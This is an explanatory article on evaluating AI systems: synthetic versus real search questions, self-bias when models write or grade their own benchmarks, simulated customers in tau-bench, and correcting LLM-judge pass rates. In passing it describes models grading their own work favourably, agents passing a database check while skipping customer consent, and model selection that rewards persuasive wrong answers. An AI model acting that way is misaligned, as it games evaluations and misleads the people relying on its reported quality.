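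These terms explained less than 2% of the variation in search scores. General differences in vocabulary mattered more, partly because they led the search engine to documents that nobody had labelled for relevance. People had labelled 91% of the top ten results for human queries, but only 59% for queries that models wrote without special instructions. The model-written queries scored lower than the human ones on a common measure of search quality (0.161 against 0.203), but higher on a measure designed to tolerate missing labels (0.213 against 0.169). An evaluator could therefore conclude that the model-written queries were harder or easier than the human ones, depending on the measure.

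### The Warsaw study

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Filip Kucia and Barbara Gawlik compare generated and real questions for MiNIonek, the assistant mentioned earlier, which serves students at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. They used Google's Gemini Notebook, with its default settings, to write questions from the faculty's web pages and PDFs. The real questions came from 89 students who answered a survey that asked what they had recently needed to know about their studies.

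| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,851 | 322 |
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Different source pages | 165 | 53 |
| Share answered by the three most used pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| No single source page | 0% | 49% |

The figures for source pages cover only the 165 student questions that had a source page. The academic calendar was the source for a quarter of them. The calendar category made up 7.5% of all student questions, but Gemini Notebook wrote none in that category. Internships made up more than four times as large a share of its questions as of the students'.

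Kucia and Gawlik then tested three search configurations. Dense search represents questions and pages as lists of numbers that capture their meaning, and returns the pages closest to the question. Keyword search looks for words that appear in both the question and the page, and gives rare words more weight. Hybrid search combines the two. The scores below are Hit@5, the share of questions with the correct page in the first five results.

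| Configuration | Generated questions | Students' questions | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense search, ChromaDB database | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 s |
| Dense search, Qdrant database | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 s |
| Hybrid search, Qdrant database | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 s |

In Qdrant, adding keyword search to dense search raised the score on generated questions by 4.7 points. A 16-word question written from a page is likely to share several words with it, and some of those words may be rare enough to identify the page. A student who types "Timetable?" provides only one word, which probably appears on many pages, so keyword search adds little to dense search for such a question.

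A team that relied on the generated questions would have chosen hybrid search, which took 1.7 times as long as dense search in the same database and eight times as long as the fastest configuration. Hybrid search had no visible benefit on the students' questions, where it scored 1.8 points lower than dense search in Qdrant. That difference is only three of the 165 questions, too few to show that dense search was more accurate for students.

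The evidence for the large drop in scores is much stronger. When Kucia and Gawlik repeatedly drew random samples of 165 generated questions, hybrid search never scored below 82.4%, so the difference in size between the two sets can't explain the drop. The drop also remained after they controlled for topic, and it appeared in six of the seven largest categories that both sets shared. Reweighting the generated questions by topic would therefore not have closed the gap.

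Hit@5 is also hard to interpret when so many questions need the same few pages. Always returning the five pages that students needed most would score 54.5% on the students' questions and 23.3% on the generated ones. None of the three configurations beat this baseline on the students' questions. The comparison somewhat favors the baseline, which uses the students' own questions to pick the five pages. Still, a score of about 54% is weak evidence that a search engine matches pages to what students ask.

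These scores leave out the 157 student questions without a source page. Some needed personal details or live data, and others were too ambiguous. The right response might be to ask for clarification, decline or refer the student to staff. The generated set can't test any of these responses because all its questions are answerable.

The main weakness of the study is that the students wrote their questions for a survey, not while using the assistant. They may have written shorter questions than they would in a conversation, which would matter most for the keyword search result because that result depends on question length. The 322 questions are also not fully independent, since many students supplied several. Two people who had helped build the document collection labelled the questions, but only one of them labelled each question, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed.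 The study covers only one faculty and one question generator.

### Real searches of a Danish encyclopedia

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, avoided the problems of a survey by using real search logs. They compared 1,000 queries from the Danish national encyclopedia with three synthetic sets of the same size. GPT-5.2 wrote the first set from encyclopedia articles, and an older model rewrote that set once as natural questions and once as short keyword phrases.

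One way to improve search is to have a language model write a hypothetical answer and then look for articles that resemble it. Answering a query this way took 96 seconds, compared with 37 seconds for hybrid search. Hussain and Nielbo compared using this method for every query with using a cascade, which starts with hybrid search and has the model write a hypothetical answer only if that search finds nothing. A judge scored the answers from 1 to 5.

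| Queries | Average length | Cascade's score minus the score for always using a hypothetical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 7.0 words | +0.140 |
| Generated, original wording | 21.5 words | −0.048 |
| Generated, rewritten as questions | 14.4 words | +0.010 |
| Generated, rewritten as keywords | 6.5 words | −0.139 |

The cascade was better and about a third faster for real users, but the alternative did better on two of the three synthetic sets. The keyword set was closest to the real queries in length, yet it gave the most misleading result. A real user might type a topic, such as "human anatomy", while a typical synthetic phrase combined impressionism, French painting, the nineteenth century and style. Matching the length of real queries is therefore not enough to make synthetic ones realistic. Giving GPT-5.2 real queries as a guide to style didn't solve the problem either.

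Here, adding keyword search to dense search increased the share of real users' queries with any results from 62.6% to 72.2%, whereas in Warsaw it had no visible benefit. This is probably because an encyclopedia article usually contains the name of its topic, while a student's question about when the session ends may share few words with the academic calendar. The best search method for short queries depends on the documents as well as the queries.

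Hussain and Nielbo's most striking comparison is less convincing. They write that the synthetic queries suggest a need for language-model help in over 90% of cases, while only 27.8% of real queries need it. But the 27.8% is the share of real queries for which hybrid search found nothing, and by the same measure the synthetic sets come to about 21% to 38% in their detailed results. The reversal in the table is better evidence of a mismatch, although it depends partly on the encyclopedia's policy of declining to answer when it finds no source, since the judge gave every such case the lowest score.

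### When synthetic and human tests agree

Van Elburg and colleagues tested more directly whether synthetic questions lead to the same choices as human ones. They used two public question sets based on Wikipedia and two sets of real questions about a software company's products and sales. They compared each human set, which had 94 to 100 questions, with 100 synthetic questions about the same collection.

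In one experiment, Van Elburg and colleagues kept the answering model fixed and changed how much text the search passed to it. The four versions supplied one passage, up to five, up to ten, or ten regardless of how weakly they matched the question. They found that the synthetic and human tests ranked these versions similarly. The average Kendall's tau was 0.84 when they scored answers with BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, and 0.67 with two other measures of similarity. Four systems form six pairs, so a tau of 0.67 corresponds to one pair in the wrong order.

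The other experiment kept the search fixed and compared five answering models. This time agreement was inconsistent, and tau was negative for some combinations of dataset and measure. A team could reasonably have used these synthetic questions to decide how many passages to supply, but not which model to buy.

The good agreement on search settings is consistent with the Warsaw result because the two studies changed different things. In the first, more passages generally helped with both synthetic and human questions, so the candidates kept their order even though all of them scored higher on the synthetic test. In Warsaw, the candidates differed in how they matched a question to a page, and the benefit of keyword matching depended on the question's wording. Synthetic questions are therefore more likely to rank retriever settings correctly when the benefit of a setting doesn't depend on how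 people phrase their questions.

The search experiment also had an exception. Average tau fell to 0.08 when the researchers scored how well the search ranked relevant passages. The first passage was usually enough for synthetic questions, but the version with only one passage did consistently worse on most of the human sets. A team using synthetic questions to find the least text it could safely supply might therefore choose too little.

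These comparisons are small, and the human tests also have flaws. For the two company datasets, an expert removed questions that weren't relevant or sensible, then edited answers that an existing assistant had written. Those reference answers could favour models that write like that assistant. GPT-4o wrote the synthetic questions and was also one of the five models compared, so the synthetic test may have favoured it.

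### Measuring self-bias

*Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) reported little or no sign that search queries written by GPT-4 or T5, an older Google model, favoured search systems built on the same model. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* that GPT-based systems did benefit. But their collection had only 18 queries from GPT-4, and they used their statistical model to test whether GPT-4 favoured such systems as a judge, not whether its queries favoured them.

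Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, separated these two roles. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in a given language for the others to translate. All three models translated every text, and the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations. The researchers converted the grades into ranks, with 1 as the best, and defined self-bias as follows:

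self-bias = a model's average rank on its own benchmark − its average rank on the other models' benchmarks

A negative number means that the model ranks itself better than its peers do. The table shows average ranks for translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, which have relatively little training text. The averages are close to 1 because ties were common.

| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
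|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Claude's self-bias is −0.55, which is 1.12 minus the average of 1.56 and 1.78. Claude comes first on its own benchmark and last on the other two. Peer rankings are an imperfect substitute for human judgement, since each comes from only two competitors. But all three models rank themselves first even though they can't all be the best.

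Xu and colleagues measured the effect of writing alone by scoring the translations with MetricX-QE, a separate program that estimates translation quality. They used human-written texts to measure the effect of grading alone.

| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Grades the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
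| Does both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two sources of bias compound. Self-bias increased for all three models when the model that wrote the test also did the grading. However, only Claude's combined figure is larger than its figure for grading alone. This comparison is rough because the texts were different, but the evidence for compounding is much weaker for Gemini and GPT-4.1.

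A model can have an advantage on test material it wrote because a model with limited command of a language repeats its own patterns. In Aymara and Bemba, each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even though the instructions asked for varied topics and styles. Gemini repeated phrases excessively in 22% of its texts, and it removed the repetition better than the other models did when translating those texts.

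Self-bias was much smaller when the models wrote in English. For translation from English into Bemba or Aymara, it stayed within 0.15 of zero. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with general chatbot prompts, and describe self-bias in English and Korean as near zero. It was near zero for Gemini and Claude, but about −0.2 for GPT-4.1 in English, Korean and Bemba, so a model's fluency in a language doesn't guarantee a neutral test.

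### The role of wrong answers

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, studied tests with definite answers, using human-written benchmarks as the standard. They divided a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, which allows for differences in difficulty between tests. Self-bias was then:

self-bias = relative accuracy on the model's own test − relative accuracy on the human-written test

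Across seven models, the average was 0.103 for mathematics and 0.058 for language understanding. A model that matched the group average on the human-written mathematics test would therefore score about 10% above average on the one it wrote itself.

Yuan and colleagues separated three causes. They isolated writing style by having each model reword human-written questions. They isolated subject matter by keeping the model's own questions but having OpenAI's o3-mini reword them and supply the answers. They isolated wrong labels by keeping the human-written questions and using the model's own answers as the answer key. Wrong labels accounted for 67% of the total in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. Subject matter contributed 18% and 11%, and style 15% and 9%.

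Wrong labels inflate a model's score when the model wrote them itself, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. If a model answers a question with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it will agree with a label it gave earlier with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. If another model with the opposite tendencies supplied the label, agreement would be 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. These percentages are the same whichever answer is correct. Yuan and colleagues prove more generally that, averaged over a group of models, a model's agreement with its own labels is at least as high as its agreement with labels drawn from the whole group.

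Both studies suggest that self-bias comes more from deciding what counts as a good answer than from writing the question. A team that has little time for human work would therefore probably gain more by having people check the answers than rewrite the questions.

### How well the remedies work

To get more varied texts, Xu and colleagues kept the 50 of each model's 200 texts that least resembled the others. Compared with a random 50, this reduced the self-bias from writing alone from −0.21 to −0.17 for Gemini and from −0.24 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1, and it changed Claude's from −0.05 to +0.05. But when the same model also graded, only Gemini improved much, from −0.34 to −0.25. Claude went from −0.62 to −0.60, and GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

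Yuan and colleagues had several models share their lists of topics, reword one another's questions, and review their labels after receiving the other models' answers. They then mixed the resulting tests, giving more weight to those that agreed with the overall mixture. The table shows the results for mathematics.

| Test | Self-bias | Correlation with human-written test |
|---|---|---|
| Written by one model | 0.121 | 0.79 |
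| With shared topics, rewording and label checks | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| Equal mixture of several models' tests | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| Weighted mixture | 0.014 | 0.94 |

Across all tasks and both methods of writing questions, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The full procedure used about 30% more tokens, the units of text that providers usually charge for.

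Most of the reduction in self-bias came from mixing questions from several models, partly because when five models contribute equally, each writes only a fifth of the test. Weighting made almost no difference with three models, where self-bias was 0.030 with weighting and 0.031 without. With seven models, it was 0.005 with weighting and 0.008 without. A team could therefore get most of the benefit by combining equal numbers of questions from several models.

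Mixing questions from several models can't remove a bias that all the models share, such as one toward long, answerable questions. The human-written benchmarks in this study were academic tests, so a correlation of 0.94 with one of them doesn't show that the mixture predicts performance with real users.

### What synthetic tests can show

Kucia and Gawlik defend synthetic questions as a test of whether a system can find information anywhere in its collection. Their synthetic questions covered 165 pages, while the students' answerable questions covered 53. If a page about a rare scholarship never appears in the search results, a synthetic question can reveal the problem before a student needs the page. A high score is useful too, but it shows only that the system can find pages when someone asks a clear question about information in the collection.

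New synthetic questions also have an advantage over old human-written ones, which may have entered a model's training data. Yuan and colleagues noticed that some models did relatively badly on nearly every model-written test. In a statistical check, two of the seven models showed signs of having seen the human-written mathematics benchmark in training, and four showed signs of having seen the human-written language-understanding benchmark. Those models' scores on the human-written benchmarks may have been inflated.

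Synthetic tests can also help compare models that differ widely in quality. Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude all ranked three weaker open-weight models in the same order on translation from Bemba, despite their bias when ranking themselves. Self-bias matters most when a buyer chooses between models of similar quality and one of them wrote or graded the test.

A team can check whether synthetic questions would lead to the right choice of system by comparing the rankings they produce with those from real questions. *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation* (2026) makes this comparison for searches in which people try to identify something whose name they can't remember. It uses real requests collected from question-and-answer sites and 27 search systems for each of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Good agreement would support using the synthetic questions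 to compare similar search systems, but not to choose an answering model, where van Elburg and colleagues found much less agreement.

Synthetic questions alone can't show how accurate a system will be for its users, or how often they will ask for something it can't answer. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions before launch. With 100 answerable questions and a true success rate of 55%, the standard error is about five percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a 30-point drop like the one in Warsaw, but not to choose between two search engines whose scores differ by two points.

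## Simulated users in place of people

Model-written test questions can replace a user's first message, but an agent usually has to hold a whole conversation. The user's later messages depend on what the agent does, so developers can't write them in advance. Instead, they often have a second language model play the user.

### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of this kind. An agent serves a shop's customers in 115 tasks and an airline's in another 50. It has a written policy and software tools for reading and changing a database of orders or reservations. A language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see.

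In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, Davis prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know how much each would save. The two models exchange messages until the simulated customer ends the conversation. A program then checks the database and the agent's messages. The agent passes only if it recorded the return of the bottle, changed nothing else in the database, and included the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages.

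This check works only if each task has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore tested each instruction with an agent and rewrote it until they found no ambiguity. As a result, the simulated customer starts with settled preferences, unlike many real customers.

A simulated user writes the user's messages and can also rate the agent afterwards, as a customer might in a survey. τ-bench uses it only for the messages and judges the agent with the database check. Mistakes in the messages change the agent's inputs, while mistakes in the ratings change the labels.

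### People and simulators on the same tasks

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers with 451 people in the United States. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, producing 495 conversations with an agent running on GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer with the same agent.

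They summarised the results in the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores out of 100. Four of the scores compare behaviour, such as how often simulated and human users write very short messages or express uncertainty. If a behaviour has frequency *M* among simulated users and *H* among people, its score is:

100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so the politeness score is about 48. The fifth score compares the agent's success rates with simulated and human users on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares survey ratings.

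The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The groups of people scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with one another.

| Part of the index | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Amount and timing of information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Survey ratings | 74.3 | 97.4 |

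Communication style accounts for about seven of the 17 points between them, and the agent's success rate for less than one. A simulator can therefore have a low index and still give roughly the right success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's index was only 60.3, but when it played the customer, the agent's success rates differed from those with people by 8.1 points on average, no more than the groups of people differed from one another. An evaluator who wants to measure success should look at the success-rate part of the index, which Zhou and colleagues report separately.

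The index can also miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), a different team, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, instructed simulated users to approve broken work. The behavioural part of the index scored normal simulators above these faulty ones only 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Making simulators sound human would not solve this problem, because a simulated customer who sounds natural can still accept work that a real one would reject. In *TRACER* (2026), people could tell general-purpose models from real users in over 98% of cases, but they did no better than chance with a specially trained simulator.

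### Why cooperative users raise the success rate

The agent passed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It passed more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%, which is about 14 points too high.

One retail task, in which a customer wants to return an air purifier, shows how this can happen. When the agent asked for identification, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". That failed, so the participant tried a user ID, and later couldn't say which order contained the purifier. The conversation took eight customer turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, needed three because it answered in full sentences and confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. Each extra turn gives the agent another chance to misread a fragment or act on a guess.

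Simulated customers also make it easier for the agent to recover from its own mistakes. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong reservation. The human participant repeated that it was wrong without explaining further, while GPT-4o, as the simulated customer, apologised and gave the agent something else to do.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues did not measure how much each of these behaviours raises the success rate. *ECom-Bench* (2025) varied similar traits separately, using simulated customers and 20 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded 58.3% of the time when the customer was calm, patient and clear. Success fell to 55.0% when the customer was angry, 48.1% when impatient, 45.0% when vague and 40.0% when all three. The researchers picked tasks where personality mattered, so these drops are probably larger than usual, but they suggest that vague customers cause more trouble than angry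 ones.

A lower success rate doesn't make a simulator realistic. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users or human-like behaviour than it did with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions.

Prompting a simulator to be more difficult can make it more like human users in some ways and less in others. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for humans. But its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the average error in the agent's success rate grew from 18 to 29 points.

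### Ratings and the database check

Language models also tended to rate the agent higher than the participants did. On a three-point question about whether the agent seemed human, GPT-5.1's ratings averaged 1.11 points higher, which is more than half the scale. Its overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. Its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than people's, so subtracting a fixed amount from every rating would not correct the errors.

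The database check was only weakly associated with participants' judgements, at 0.168 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed.

Neither the customer's judgment nor the check is always better. An agent that grants a forbidden refund may please the customer but fail the check. Participants may also overlook a wrong order because they will never receive the goods. But the check covers only the outcome and the required information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the policy by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass.

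### Different simulators and different speakers

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of simulator affects scores. The study kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two developers could therefore report scores nearly nine points apart for the same agent. The effect was smaller in *AppWorld-UL* (2026), where a GPT-5.5 agent's scores on the two measures of success had standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.4 points across simulators.

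Seshadri and colleagues also recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They grouped retail tasks by how many of five runs the agent had passed with a simulated customer, and chose three tasks for each count from zero to five. With US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never passed in simulation and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had passed in three of five runs. The simulator thus underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

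Chance probably explains part of the result for the hardest tasks. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time, so some of these tasks were probably easier than they looked. Chance is a weaker explanation for the moderately difficult tasks, because 60% is close to the agent's average of 67.8% on all retail tasks with the same simulator, although each level contains only three tasks.

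The simulator also stood in for some speakers better than for others. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34. The last column gives the difference between the agent's success rates with people and with simulated customers, averaged across difficulty levels.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average difference from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
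| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. With simulated users, it succeeded 50% of the time on these tasks, which was about right on average for the first group but about 11 points too high for the second. The first group was White and the second Black, so the gap between them may not be due to dialect alone. Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

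### The human participants were also playing roles

The people in both studies played customers by following assigned instructions, some of them complicated. In one of Seshadri and colleagues' tasks, an order costs more than the customer's card can cover, and the participant has to work through four possible solutions in a set order. Unlike real customers, who don't have to memorise their own wishes, participants can misread or forget such instructions.

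The role-playing may have made the agent's success rate with people too low. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people, compared with 40% of those with simulators. If role-playing caused some of the human errors, simulators may inflate the success rate by less than the comparison suggests.

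Other features of the studies could have the opposite effect, and the net effect is unknown. Participants lost no money when the agent made a mistake, so they were probably calmer than real customers would be. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also used GPT-5 to discard conversations with poor role-playing, which may have removed some confused users.

### Which behaviour such a test favours

No study has measured whether choosing agents by their τ-bench scores favours particular habits with real customers. But the test seems likely to favour agents that act quickly and accurately on complete requests. An agent gains little from asking a good question if the customer has already supplied the answer. An agent that guesses instead of asking might also do well with a simulated customer but cancel the wrong order for a real customer.

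By the same reasoning, a test with cooperative users gives little evidence of whether an agent can recover from a user's confusion, calm an angry customer or notice that someone has named the wrong order. An agent can also pass the database check without getting the customer's consent to a change.

In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) measured part of this effect, though only with simulated users. They trained a small model on successful conversations with cooperative customers, then tested it on booking tasks.

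| Simulated customers in the test | Trained on cooperative customers | Trained on difficult customers too |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Also ask for unavailable services | 61.2% | 85.7% |
| Send very short or unfinished messages | 73.0% | 78.4% |

The researchers kept only test conversations in which the customer eventually supplied all the necessary information, so missing facts don't explain the failures. A developer who tested the first version only with cooperative customers would have seen a score above 90% and little reason to change the training. In a separate test, five larger models all apologised much more often when customers were impatient, which used up some of the limited steps available for the task.

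Difficult users can also affect some candidates much more than others. In *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*, He, Kumar and colleagues (2025) made simulated customers sceptical, confused, impatient or incoherent. On retail tasks, GPT-5's performance fell by an average of 40% and GLM-4.5's by 2%. Differences this large could reverse a ranking based on cooperative users, although the researchers did not check their results with real customers.

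### Simulators for broad comparison

Zhou, Sun and colleagues still consider simulators valuable for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons. Repeating a task can reveal that an agent is unreliable. In the original τ-bench experiments, a GPT-4o agent passed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of passing a task eight times in a row was about 25%. Simulated users suit this kind of test because people would learn the task if they had to repeat it eight times.

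Simulators can also follow their instructions fairly reliably, though this does not show that they behave like real customers. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), annotators found that only four of 194 conversations contained user errors that could prevent success. *AURA* (2025) reports that simulated users departed from their instructions in 11 of 50 τ-bench airline conversations, but this did not always make the agent fail.

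Neither of the two studies that put people into τ-bench can show whether simulators rank agents correctly, because each used only one agent with its human participants. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, provide some evidence from ordinary conversation that simulators can. They asked 530 people from 52 countries to compare four models, then had GPT-4o play each participant. The simulated participants reproduced the overall order of the models but predicted individual judgements poorly. The human participants gave their own opinions, so the study avoided the problem of people playing a role.

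Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested nine agents on work such as building web apps and games. They compared rankings from simulated users with a ranking based on real users' reactions, which a language model had labelled. The best simulator reached a Kendall's tau of 0.67, so it put about six of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order. The simulator that behaved most like real users overall reached only 0.44, or about ten wrong pairs. This level of agreement may be enough to eliminate weak agents, but not to choose between agents of similar quality.

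Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking holds. Real customers with their own requests would make this check more realistic. But their requests would not come with a correct database outcome written in advance, so someone would have to judge each result.

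## Judges checked on answers unlike those they will grade

Evaluators often use a judge to decide whether an agent handled a real request correctly, and use a calibration set to correct for the judge's mistakes. The correction works only if the judge makes similar mistakes on the calibration answers and on the agent's answers. This is doubtful when the calibration answers came from a different model, or when testers created the wrong answers by inserting errors into correct ones.

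### Two ways to correct a pass rate

A measure called Youden's J combines a judge's sensitivity, *q*₁ (the share of correct answers it passes), with its specificity, *q*₀ (the share of incorrect answers it rejects):

*J* = *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1

Since 1 − *q*₀ is the share of incorrect answers that the judge passes, *J* is the share of correct answers it passes minus the share of incorrect answers it passes. A perfect judge has a *J* of 1. A judge that passes everything, or decides by tossing a coin, has a *J* of 0, and its verdicts give no information about which answers are correct.

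Let *θ* be the true accuracy of the system under test. Correct answers that the judge passes make up *θq*₁ of the total, and incorrect answers that it passes make up (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀). The raw pass rate is therefore:

*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀)

Collecting the terms in *θ* gives *p* = *θJ* + 1 − *q*₀, so a gain of one point in true accuracy raises the pass rate by only *J* points. Solving for *θ* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

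*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / *J*

The evaluator estimates *q*₁ and *q*₀ from the calibration set. The formula works only when *J* is above zero, and it becomes unstable as *J* approaches zero.

Prediction-powered inference is a more general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels. In its simplest form, the evaluator subtracts the judge's average error on the calibration set from its pass rate on the new answers:

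estimate = pass rate on new answers − (pass rate on calibration set − true accuracy on calibration set)

If the judge passes 60% of the calibration answers and people find that 50% are correct, the evaluator subtracts ten percentage points from every new pass rate.

### Three worked cases

Suppose a judge has *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.7 on its calibration set, so *J* = 0.6, and half of the calibration answers are correct. The table shows what an evaluator would report for three sets of new answers.

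| New answers | True accuracy | Raw pass rate | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same population | 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| More correct answers | 80% | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| More persuasive wrong answers | 50% | 70% | 67% | 60% |

When the new answers come from the same population as the calibration set, both corrections recover the true accuracy. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.60 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.50, and the prediction-powered estimate is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50.

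In a prevalence shift, the share of correct answers changes but the judge's error rates stay the same. If 80% of the new answers are correct, the judge passes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of them. Rogan–Gladen still gives the right result, because (0.78 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.80. The prediction-powered estimate subtracts ten points and gives 68%, which is 12 points too low. This is worse than making no correction, which would give an estimate only two points too low.

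Suppose that a new model is right half the time, but its wrong answers are more persuasive and the judge rejects only half of them. The judge then passes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% of the answers. An evaluator who still uses the old specificity of 0.7 estimates the model's accuracy as (0.70 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 67%. With the correct specificity of 0.5, *J* falls to 0.4 and the formula gives the true accuracy, (0.70 − 0.5) / 0.4 = 50%.

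This error can lead a developer to choose the worse model. Suppose a second model is right 60% of the time and its wrong answers are no more persuasive than those in the calibration set. The judge passes 66% of its answers, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate is 60%, which is correct. The persuasive model scores higher on this estimate (67% to 60%), although its true accuracy is ten points lower. It also scores higher on the raw pass rate (70% to 66%) and the prediction-powered estimate (60% to 56%). A developer who repeatedly chose models this way would be selecting for persuasive mistakes.

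### When only the share of correct answers changes

Lee and colleagues studied prevalence shift with a simulated judge that had these error rates. They compared five ways to estimate the accuracy of the new answers, which they held at 50% while varying the accuracy of the calibration set from 25% to 75%. The table shows what the formulas give at three points in that range, ignoring sampling error.

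| Estimate | Calibration set 25% correct | Calibration set 50% correct | Calibration set 75% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy of the calibration set itself | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Prediction-powered | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Conditional calibration | 32% | 50% | 66% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Conditional calibration measures the share of correct answers among those the judge passed and among those it rejected in the calibration set, then applies these shares to the judge's new verdicts. But the shares depend on how common correct answers are. When correct answers rise from 25% to 75% of the calibration set, the share of passed answers that are correct rises from 50% to 90%.

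Rogan–Gladen remains unbiased because it uses only *q*₁ and *q*₀, which Lee and colleagues assume are the same in both sets. They acknowledge that this assumption may fail if an answer's length, its style or the type of prompt influences the judge. They suggest estimating separate error rates for, say, short and long answers, correcting each group and combining the results. This would help only with differences that the evaluator has recorded, and each group needs its own labels.

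### The cost in labels

Dividing by *J* also enlarges random error. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate as:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / *J*²

Here *n* is the number of new answers, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers in the calibration set. More judging reduces only the term that contains *n*. With 100 calibration answers of each kind and an unlimited number of new answers, the judge in the worked cases gives a standard error of 4.6 points when true accuracy is 50%. That is a 95% range about 18 points wide. (The ten-point range mentioned earlier for 200 labels applies to scores near zero, where the range can't extend any lower.)

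If people labelled 200 of the new answers directly, the standard error would be only 3.5 points, so the evaluator would do better without the judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 85% on both before calibrating it can give a more precise result than direct labelling. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between answers from two anonymous models, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences.

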